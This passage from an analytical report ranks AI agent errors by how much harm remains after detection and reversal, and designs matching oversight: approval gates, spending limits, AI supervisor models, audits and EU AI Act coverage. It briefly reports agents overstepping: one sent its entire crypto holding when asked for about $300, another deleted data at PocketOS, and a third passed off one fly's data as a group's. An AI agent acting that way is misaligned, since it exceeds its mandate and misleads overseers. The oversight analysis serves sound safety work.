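Looking up each combination of scores in a table is better than multiplying the scores, but these particular tables don't suit agents. In a factory, it makes sense to prevent defects rather than rely on inspectors to catch them. With agents, the value of fast detection depends on the error. If an agent deletes a database that has a week of backups, recovery depends almost entirely on how soon someone notices, but noticing an instant payment quickly doesn't recover the money already sent.

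Wheeler suggests ranking by severity first, then by occurrence, then by detection, as if the ratings were the digits of one number. A reader of the article pointed out that 811 would then outrank 799, although the second failure is nearly as severe and far more common. This method would also rank a harmful but almost impossible agent error above a less harmful one that happens every week.

Researchers working on AI agents are repeating some of these habits. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts FMEA to agents by combining severity, probability and exposure. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives each kind of failure one severity rating based on scope, reversibility, autonomy and detectability, and calls the ratings illustrative. Because each rating merges all four factors, it can't show whether faster detection would help.

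Risk matrices, the coloured grids that cross frequency with severity, avoid multiplication but have related problems. Suppose a matrix separates errors that happen less than once a year from those that happen one to ten times a year, and puts all losses between $1,000 and $10,000 in the same row. It rates an error that happens 1.1 times a year and costs $1,100 each time above one that happens 0.9 times a year and costs $9,000, even though the expected annual loss from the second is nearly seven times as large.

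*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, its ranking can be worse than a random one. Agent errors may well follow that pattern, since agents probably misfile expenses far more often than they miss deadlines for filing lawsuits.

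### Ranking the action types

The table below applies the formula to example errors from the sector sections, each with $10,000 at stake. Reversing an error costs $200 unless the example gives another price.

| Error | Expected loss in a good case | Expected loss in a bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Instant payment to the wrong account | $10,000, since nobody has to return it | $10,000 |
| Wrong deadline for a lawsuit | Almost nothing, if someone notices before the real deadline | $10,000 |
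| Goods sent to the wrong address | $240, if the carrier hasn't loaded them | $10,000, if a stranger keeps them |
| Deleted database that staff open every 30 days | $200, with 35 days of backups | About $7,800, if the last good backup expires after six days and 14 hours |
| ACH payment to the wrong recipient | $200, if the company checks daily | About $7,700, if it checks every 30 days |
| Overpaid customs duty | $200, with an audit every year | About $3,400, with an audit every two years |
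| Mistaken share purchase | $25, if the firm sells within five minutes | $300, if it sells the next day after a 3 percent fall |

Under the bad-case assumption for the ACH payment, for instance, an error waits anywhere from 0 to 30 days for the next check. The reversal window is about seven calendar days, so about 23 percent of errors are found while they can still be reversed.

Most of these ranges overlap, so the evidence is not precise enough to rank the action types from 1 to 42. The underlying classes are also uncertain, because the reviewer in Waghmare and Sufi agreed with only about half of the draft classes. It is more defensible to sort the action types into three groups. More than half of the harm usually remains in the first group, and less than a tenth usually remains in the last. The middle group contains action types that could fall on either side of those limits, depending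 mainly on when someone finds the error.

The grouping is a judgment based on the sector tables. It counts only remedies that someone has a duty to provide or that the company itself controls.

| Sector | Most harm remains | Depends on detection | Little harm remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software operations | None | Hidden flaw in code; deletion of rarely used data; too much access; revoking a program's access | Visible fault in code; outage after a deployment; deletion of data in daily use; revoking a person's access |
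| Finance | Instant or wire payment; cryptocurrency transfer | Small trade; ACH payment; card purchase; bookkeeping entry in the wrong category; wrong refusal of credit; wrong approval of credit | Trade that breaches a limit; bookkeeping entry with a wrong amount |
| Healthcare administration | Wrong approval of treatment | Billing code too high; billing code too low; wrong refusal of treatment; lost referral; false record entry; missing record entry | Request with missing documents; wrong appointment |
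| Legal filing | Filing that triggers an order; missed deadline to sue or appeal | Non-existent case; misdescribed case; missed deadline within a case; privileged document sent to the opponent; confidential document on a public docket | None |
| Logistics | Wrong declaration of temperature-sensitive goods | Too much stock; too little stock; delivery instruction; too much duty; too little duty; wrong declaration of dangerous goods | Freight booking or dispatch |

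Six action types are in the first group, 27 in the middle and nine in the last. The first and last groups are fairly stable, because their action types stay there for any plausible detection time at a company with ordinary controls. For the middle group, two companies with the same agent could get opposite results, so each would have to use its own detection times.

### Bodily harm and money

The groups are based on how much of the harm remains, not how severe it is. A wrong approval of treatment is in the first group mainly because somebody has already spent the money. A missing allergy is only in the middle group, even though it can be fatal. One could therefore object that injury and financial loss can't be measured on the same scale at all.

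The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* guidance allows one matrix to cover different kinds of loss only if they can be expressed in common terms, such as money. Nagaraj and Lee doubt that this is possible for agents, because there is no defensible way to put a dollar value on a leaked customer record. Srivastava also refuses to convert non-financial harms into money to add them up. One option for those harms is to estimate the probability that an error causes harm of a stated severity, such as an injury that needs hospital treatment.

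The objection is right that payment losses and injuries shouldn't be added together, but a company that scores them separately still has to choose which to reduce. Suppose an hour of a reviewer's time can either prevent $5,000 in expected payment losses or reduce the chance of a severe injury to a patient by one in 1,000. A company that spends the hour on payments is treating the prevention of that injury as worth less than $5 million. It should calculate this figure and consider whether it could justify the choice to the patient.

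The seven action types that can directly injure someone need their own list: wrong refusals and approvals of treatment, lost referrals, false and missing entries in patient records, and wrong declarations of dangerous or temperature-sensitive goods. All are in healthcare administration or logistics, although a hidden flaw in hospital software could also cause injury.

The evidence is too thin to put the seven in order, though it is best for wrong refusals.

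### Ranking the sectors

There is no neutral way to combine a sector's action types into one score, so the table ranks the sectors under three rules. A rank of 1 is the worst, and a range means the evidence doesn't separate the sectors.

| Sector | Worst action type | Volume of actions | Harm to people who did not choose the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare administration | 1–2 | 3–5 | 1 |
| Logistics | 1–2 | 3–5 | 2–5 |
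| Legal filing | 3–4 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Software operations | 3–5 | 1–2 | 3–5 |
| Finance | 4–5 | 1–2 | 3–5 |

If we rank sectors by their worst types of action, healthcare administration and logistics come first because an error in either can kill someone. Legal filing and software operations come next because money can't easily make up for a lost chance to challenge a conviction or for a leak of private data. Finance is probably last because its errors mostly lose people money, though an applicant wrongly refused a mortgage may lose a particular house.

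Accounting for the volume of agent activity nearly reverses the ranking. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, software engineering had about twelve times as many as finance. Healthcare and legal work had even fewer than finance, and logistics is probably small too. If errors are equally frequent and put equal value at stake, software comes first as long as its average error leaves at least a twelfth as much harm as the average financial error. Software's lead isn't certain, because many of its calls were probably edits to undeployed code, which don't count as software operations here.

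The third rule is based on who bears the loss. Patients rarely choose the agent that handles their referral or insurance request, and most errors in healthcare administration affect them. Clients don't usually choose their lawyer's agent either, but they can at least sue the lawyer. In finance and logistics, the company that deployed the agent bears much of the loss. The main exception is dangerous goods, which is why logistics could rank as high as second. Software errors harm both the company and its customers.

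Legal filing never comes first, but it could be third under all three rules, and no other sector can keep the same place throughout. Healthcare administration is first or joint first under both rules based on the harm from an error. It ranks lower under the volume rule only because agents don't yet do much of this work, and it would rise if its share of agent actions grew. The order of finance, software and logistics depends so much on the rule that an assessor who states an order should also name the rule.

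### Whether sectors are the right unit

Differences within a sector may be larger than those between sectors, which would make a sector ranking useless. In finance, for example, a $10,000 error can cost $25 if it is a purchase of shares that the firm quickly sells, or the full $10,000 if it is an instant payment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) divides the actions of financial agents into twelve classes. Drafts for a person to review are fully reversible, while moving funds and filing a report with a regulator are irreversible.

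This objection is largely right. Every sector has action types in at least two of the three groups, and three of the five sectors have action types in every group. Knowing that an agent works in finance is little help in predicting how serious its next error will be. A company that supervised all of its finance agents the same way would waste effort on bookkeeping entries and probably neglect payments.

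Sectors are still useful for finding the inputs to the formula. Reversal windows come from payment rules, court rules and customs law, which follow sector lines fairly closely, and detection often varies by sector too. For a new type of action, such as filing insurance appeals, an assessor can start with the sector's rules and the people likely to notice an error, and then score the action itself.

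## Setting oversight to match the ranking

Once a company has scored an action type, it can choose controls that suit the reason its errors are costly.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Found quickly | Monitoring and a tested rollback, as for a deployment that causes an outage | A spending limit, holding period or approval gate, as for a cryptocurrency transfer |
| Found slowly | Sampling, reconciliation and outside audit, as for a customs entry with too much duty | A check before the action and an audit after it, as for a missing allergy in a patient record |

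Partnership on AI also considers an agent's "affordances", such as whether it remembers earlier sessions and chooses its own tools. Agents with more freedom need stricter controls, because their errors can build up over several steps in ways that are hard to notice. So an agent that follows a fixed workflow could reasonably have a higher spending limit than one that plans its own.

### One example of each combination

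Suppose one deployment in 100 causes an outage that costs $50 a minute, and good alarms and a practised rollback limit each outage to ten minutes. The expected loss is $5 per deployment. Having an engineer review every deployment for 15 minutes would cost about $20 in wages, four times the most it could save. But a deployment that deletes a database column should wait for approval, because a rollback won't bring back the column's data.

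Noticing an error quickly doesn't help with a cryptocurrency transfer. The agent Lobstar Wilde sent away its entire holding after a user asked for about $300. A limit of $1,000 a day, enforced by the wallet software, would have allowed the $300 and blocked the rest. The limit should cover all of a company's agents together, not each one separately.

A holding period delays an action so that someone can cancel it, but it has to last longer than it takes people to notice an error. In the English divorce case, for example, a one-day hold would have ended before the law firm noticed its mistake.

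An importer that pays too much duty usually has about 299 days to correct the entry. Suppose an agent keeps using a wrong tariff code, and each audit has a 60 percent chance of finding it. With quarterly audits, at least three take place before the first entry's deadline, and the chance of finding the error in time is about 94 percent. With one audit a year, the chance is about 49 percent. The 94 percent figure assumes that the audits are independent. If the same employee reads the same product description the same way each time, three audits are hardly better than one, which is a good reason to use an outside auditor for some of them.

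An allergy missing from a patient's file is hard to notice and can be fatal, so merging files needs checks before and after the agent acts. Suppose a clinic's agent merges 400 duplicate patient files a week. Ordinary software can compare the allergy lists before and after each proposed merge and hold any that would remove an entry, perhaps ten a week, for a nurse to check. That comparison can't find an allergy recorded only in an old letter, so staff should also ask patients about allergies at their next visit and review a sample of merged files.

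### Whether approval catches errors

An approval gate protects people only if the approver refuses incorrect actions. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this with five AI models as the approvers, supervising other AI agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. In one kind of task, an agent worked out compensation for late deliveries, which meant finding the current policy instead of an outdated one and deducting earlier refunds.

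Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email to a customer, the supervisor saw what the agent had done so far and what it was about to do. The supervisor could let the action go ahead or replace it, but could intervene only once per run. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, and the researchers didn't tell the supervisors which.

To measure whether an intervention helped, the researchers restored the simulation to just before the intervention, made the supervisor's change, and let the original agent finish the task five times. Because agents sometimes succeed on a second try, they also let the agent finish five times from the same point with its original action. The gain is the difference between the two success rates. The last column of the table shows the gain when the same model was given the whole run, including the fact that it had failed, and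 chose one action to correct.

| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs | False alarms in 25 good runs | Gain when diagnosing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 points | 2 | 47.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 points | 3 | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 points | 1 | 32.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 points | 8 | 37.1 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 points | 3 | 45.2 points |

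DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a small model that anyone can download, and no other supervisor did clearly better. Canale and Soulis conclude that, if the result holds at a larger scale, small models could check every irreversible action. That seems a reasonable use for them, as long as the company also keeps firm limits on what its agents can do, since even the best supervisor raised the success rate by less than half.

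GPT-6.1 Sol did much worse at supervising an agent live than at diagnosing its failures afterwards. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference, so the problem may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. Still, a company shouldn't choose a supervisor by how well it explains past failures.

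False alarms would matter more in ordinary use than in the test, where 71 percent of the runs were heading for failure. If only 20 of 1,000 runs were heading for failure, and the supervisor flagged good runs at DeepSeek's rate of three in 25, it would raise about 118 false alarms and at most 20 real ones. That rate is imprecise because the test had too few good runs. False alarms did no harm in the simulation, because the agent usually finished the task anyway. But if each alarm went to a person, about six out of seven would be false, and the person might start approving everything.

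The researchers kept only failures that recurred when they repeated the run, and 41 of the 62 came from a single model. One-off failures may be harder or easier to catch.

### What a human approver needs

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know an agent's limits, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. In the systems they observed, developers tended to add ways to intervene, such as confirmation prompts, but neglect the knowledge and visibility people need to use them. The person who clicks "approve" may then take the blame for an error they had no real chance to catch.

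The evidence comes from a computational biology lab that tests agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its results fell within the accepted range, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. When the researchers reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used data from one fly, which happened to be close to the average, to represent the whole group.

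Reviewing an agent's steps can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe another study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about presidents' birthplaces. The 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read. In Canale and Soulis, a run had 17 irreversible actions on average, so reviewing each for even one minute would take 17 minutes per run.

The lab's experience suggests that an approval screen should show something the reviewer can check at a glance. The lead researcher could check one analysis this way because a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, and a simple plot showed whether they did. For a payment, the screen could show the supplier's old and new account numbers side by side. The lab's experience can't be used to estimate how often a clerk would miss a wrong payment, because the researchers reviewed the work after each run and had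 the expertise to judge it.

A company can test its gate by adding wrong actions to the approval queue and using software to stop them from taking effect. If the clerks refuse 12 of 40, the gate probably catches between 18 and 45 percent of such errors. The planted errors should be as subtle as real ones, and rare enough that clerks don't start to watch for them.

### Fewer gates or more

*When Agents Act Unwatched* argues for fewer, better-placed gates. Constant approval requests can cause fatigue and superficial consent, so gates should come where an action is consequential and hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where the action affects people other than the user. This claim is argued rather than measured, though the very short reviews reported at Cigna suggest what fatigue or routine might look like. Passi and Singh add that reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable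 ones because people become complacent.

Suppose a company's agent sends 1,000 instant payments a day, and one goes to the wrong account, losing the company $10,000. Reviewers who spend two minutes on every payment catch 30 percent of the errors. This saves $3,000 a day and costs about $1,330 in wages, at $40 an hour. If they instead spend ten minutes on each of the 50 payments to new or changed accounts, they might catch 80 percent of the errors in that group. If the group contains 80 percent of all errors, reviewing only this group saves $6,400 a day and costs about $330.

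But the company has to know where its errors are. With these figures, reviewing every payment is better if fewer than a quarter of the errors are in new and changed accounts.

This uncertainty is the best argument for broad approval, and the doubts about the reversibility classes strengthen it. A gate based on the task instead of the action would also have missed the PocketOS deletion, because the agent was doing routine work in a test environment. The replay of recorded runs showed that a gate based on reversibility classes may not reduce the number of approval requests.

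It seems best to require approval for a wide range of a new agent's actions, then narrow that range once there is a record of where the agent goes wrong. Actions that people can undo quickly and cheaply are an exception, because reviewing them could cost more than it saves even if the review caught every error.

A company that buys an agent may struggle to find out where its checkpoints are. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources about agents. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37 of them, checkpoint placement in six, and recovery in two. The systems may have controls that these sources don't mention, so a buyer should ask about them.

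Approval also causes delay. If an agent makes 60 requests an hour and the reviewer can handle 50, 80 requests are waiting at the end of an eight-hour day, and the reviewer needs more than an hour and a half to clear them. Each approval gate therefore needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. A payment that nobody has approved should usually stay unsent, since paying late normally costs less than paying the wrong recipient. A legal complaint due on the last day of a limitation period should usually be filed without approval, because the plaintiff can often amend a flawed complaint later.

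### What general laws and guidance cover

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires this oversight to be in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. But the article sets no time limit for noticing an error, and it doesn't require an action's effects to be reversible, even though stopping a system is little help after it has sent an instant payment.

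Companies don't have to comply with these rules yet. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the high-risk list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

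The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* lists areas of use, such as credit scoring and emergency dispatch. The table compares this list with the ranking. Some entries depend on how courts and regulators will interpret the law.

| Action type | Place in the ranking | EU high-risk list |
|---|---|---|
| Instant payment or cryptocurrency transfer | Most harm remains | Not listed |
| Filing that triggers an order; missed deadline to sue | Most harm remains | Not listed for lawyers; the list covers AI that helps courts research and apply the law |
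| Wrong approval of treatment | Most harm remains | Listed if the agent decides eligibility for public healthcare services |
| Declaration of temperature-sensitive goods | Most harm remains | Not listed |
| Lost referral; wrong or missing patient record entry | Depends on detection, with possible injury | Not listed, apart from emergency triage |
| Wrong refusal or approval of credit | Depends on detection | Listed when the borrower is an individual |
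| Outage after a deployment | Little harm remains | Listed if the agent is a safety component of critical infrastructure |
| Freight dispatch | Little harm remains | Listed if the agent assigns drivers according to their behaviour or personal traits |

The list covers at most one of the six action types in the top group, and only in public healthcare. It can also cover an agent that assigns drivers to loads, even though a dispatcher can correct a single bad assignment in minutes.

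Some of the list's omissions make sense because the Act's oversight rules are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that pays the wrong supplier mostly harms itself, whereas a driver who keeps getting the worst routes may lose income for years without learning why. Omissions that can injure people, such as lost referrals and wrong declarations of dangerous goods, are harder to justify, though rules on medical devices or transport may cover some of them.

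The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) may settle some of the doubtful cases, although they aren't binding. They deal with "complex or agentic systems", according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The consultation closed in June 2026, and the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a final version.

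Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, from IMDA, comes closer to the ranking. It lists reversibility as a factor in how bad an error would be and recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions. In principle, this recommendation covers the whole top group. Because the framework doesn't list time to discovery, a company that follows it could still overlook errors that are easy to correct but stay hidden, such as overpaid duty or a billing code that is too low.

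Guidance based on reversibility can also be too broad. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions and sent messages as irreversible. That would include a mistaken purchase of shares that the firm quickly sells at a small loss, or a reminder with the wrong appointment time that a second message corrects.

NIST's guidance is voluntary too, and its work on agents is at an earlier stage. Its 2026 request for information concentrates on security, though it also includes questions about ways to roll back an agent's unwanted actions. NIST has since begun work on standards for agents, including how they identify themselves and receive authorisation. This could help with errors that involve too much access, as at PocketOS. But it doesn't specify which actions need approval, and a focus on security can leave out ordinary mistakes, such as an agent paying the wrong supplier.

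### When to relax a requirement

A few months without reported errors aren't enough reason to remove a control, because errors may have gone undetected. Before removing a control on a reversible action, a company should have a measured detection time, a successful recovery drill and an error rate based on a known number of actions.

The company should measure detection time as the share of errors that staff find before the reversal window closes, such as the five banking days for an ACH payment. To be 95 percent confident that staff find at least 95 percent of errors in time, it needs a test of about 60 errors in which staff find every one before the window closes.

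In a recovery drill, the people normally on duty undo an error on a copy of the system and record how long it takes. They should use the oldest backup they would rely on, and the copy should include colleagues' work from after the error, because restoring an earlier version can erase that work. PocketOS's backups seem to have disappeared along with its data, a problem that a drill deleting a test volume would have shown.

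To estimate the error rate, reviewers have to check the agent's actions against independent evidence, such as the original invoice. If they check 3,000 actions at random and find no errors, the company can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how much harm each error does. If an agent makes 1,000 bookkeeping entries a day and each error costs $5 to correct, the expected loss is at most about $5 a day, so approving every entry would be a waste. If an agent makes 1,000 instant payments a day with $10,000 at stake in each, the expected loss could still be $10,000 a day. The share of requests that clerks approve doesn't measure the error rate, because clerks who never read the requests would approve all of them.

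If an error can't be undone, detecting it quickly and practicing recovery can't justify removing a gate. The company then needs a low error rate and a limit on how much the agent can lose before someone steps in.

A company can relax a gate in stages, for example by having people approve every action at first, then a random fifth, and finally none, with audits throughout. It should go back a stage if it changes the agent's model, tools or permissions, since the old error rate may no longer apply. It should also keep planting errors in the approval queue for as long as the gate exists, because reviewers will see fewer real errors as the agent improves and may get worse at spotting them.
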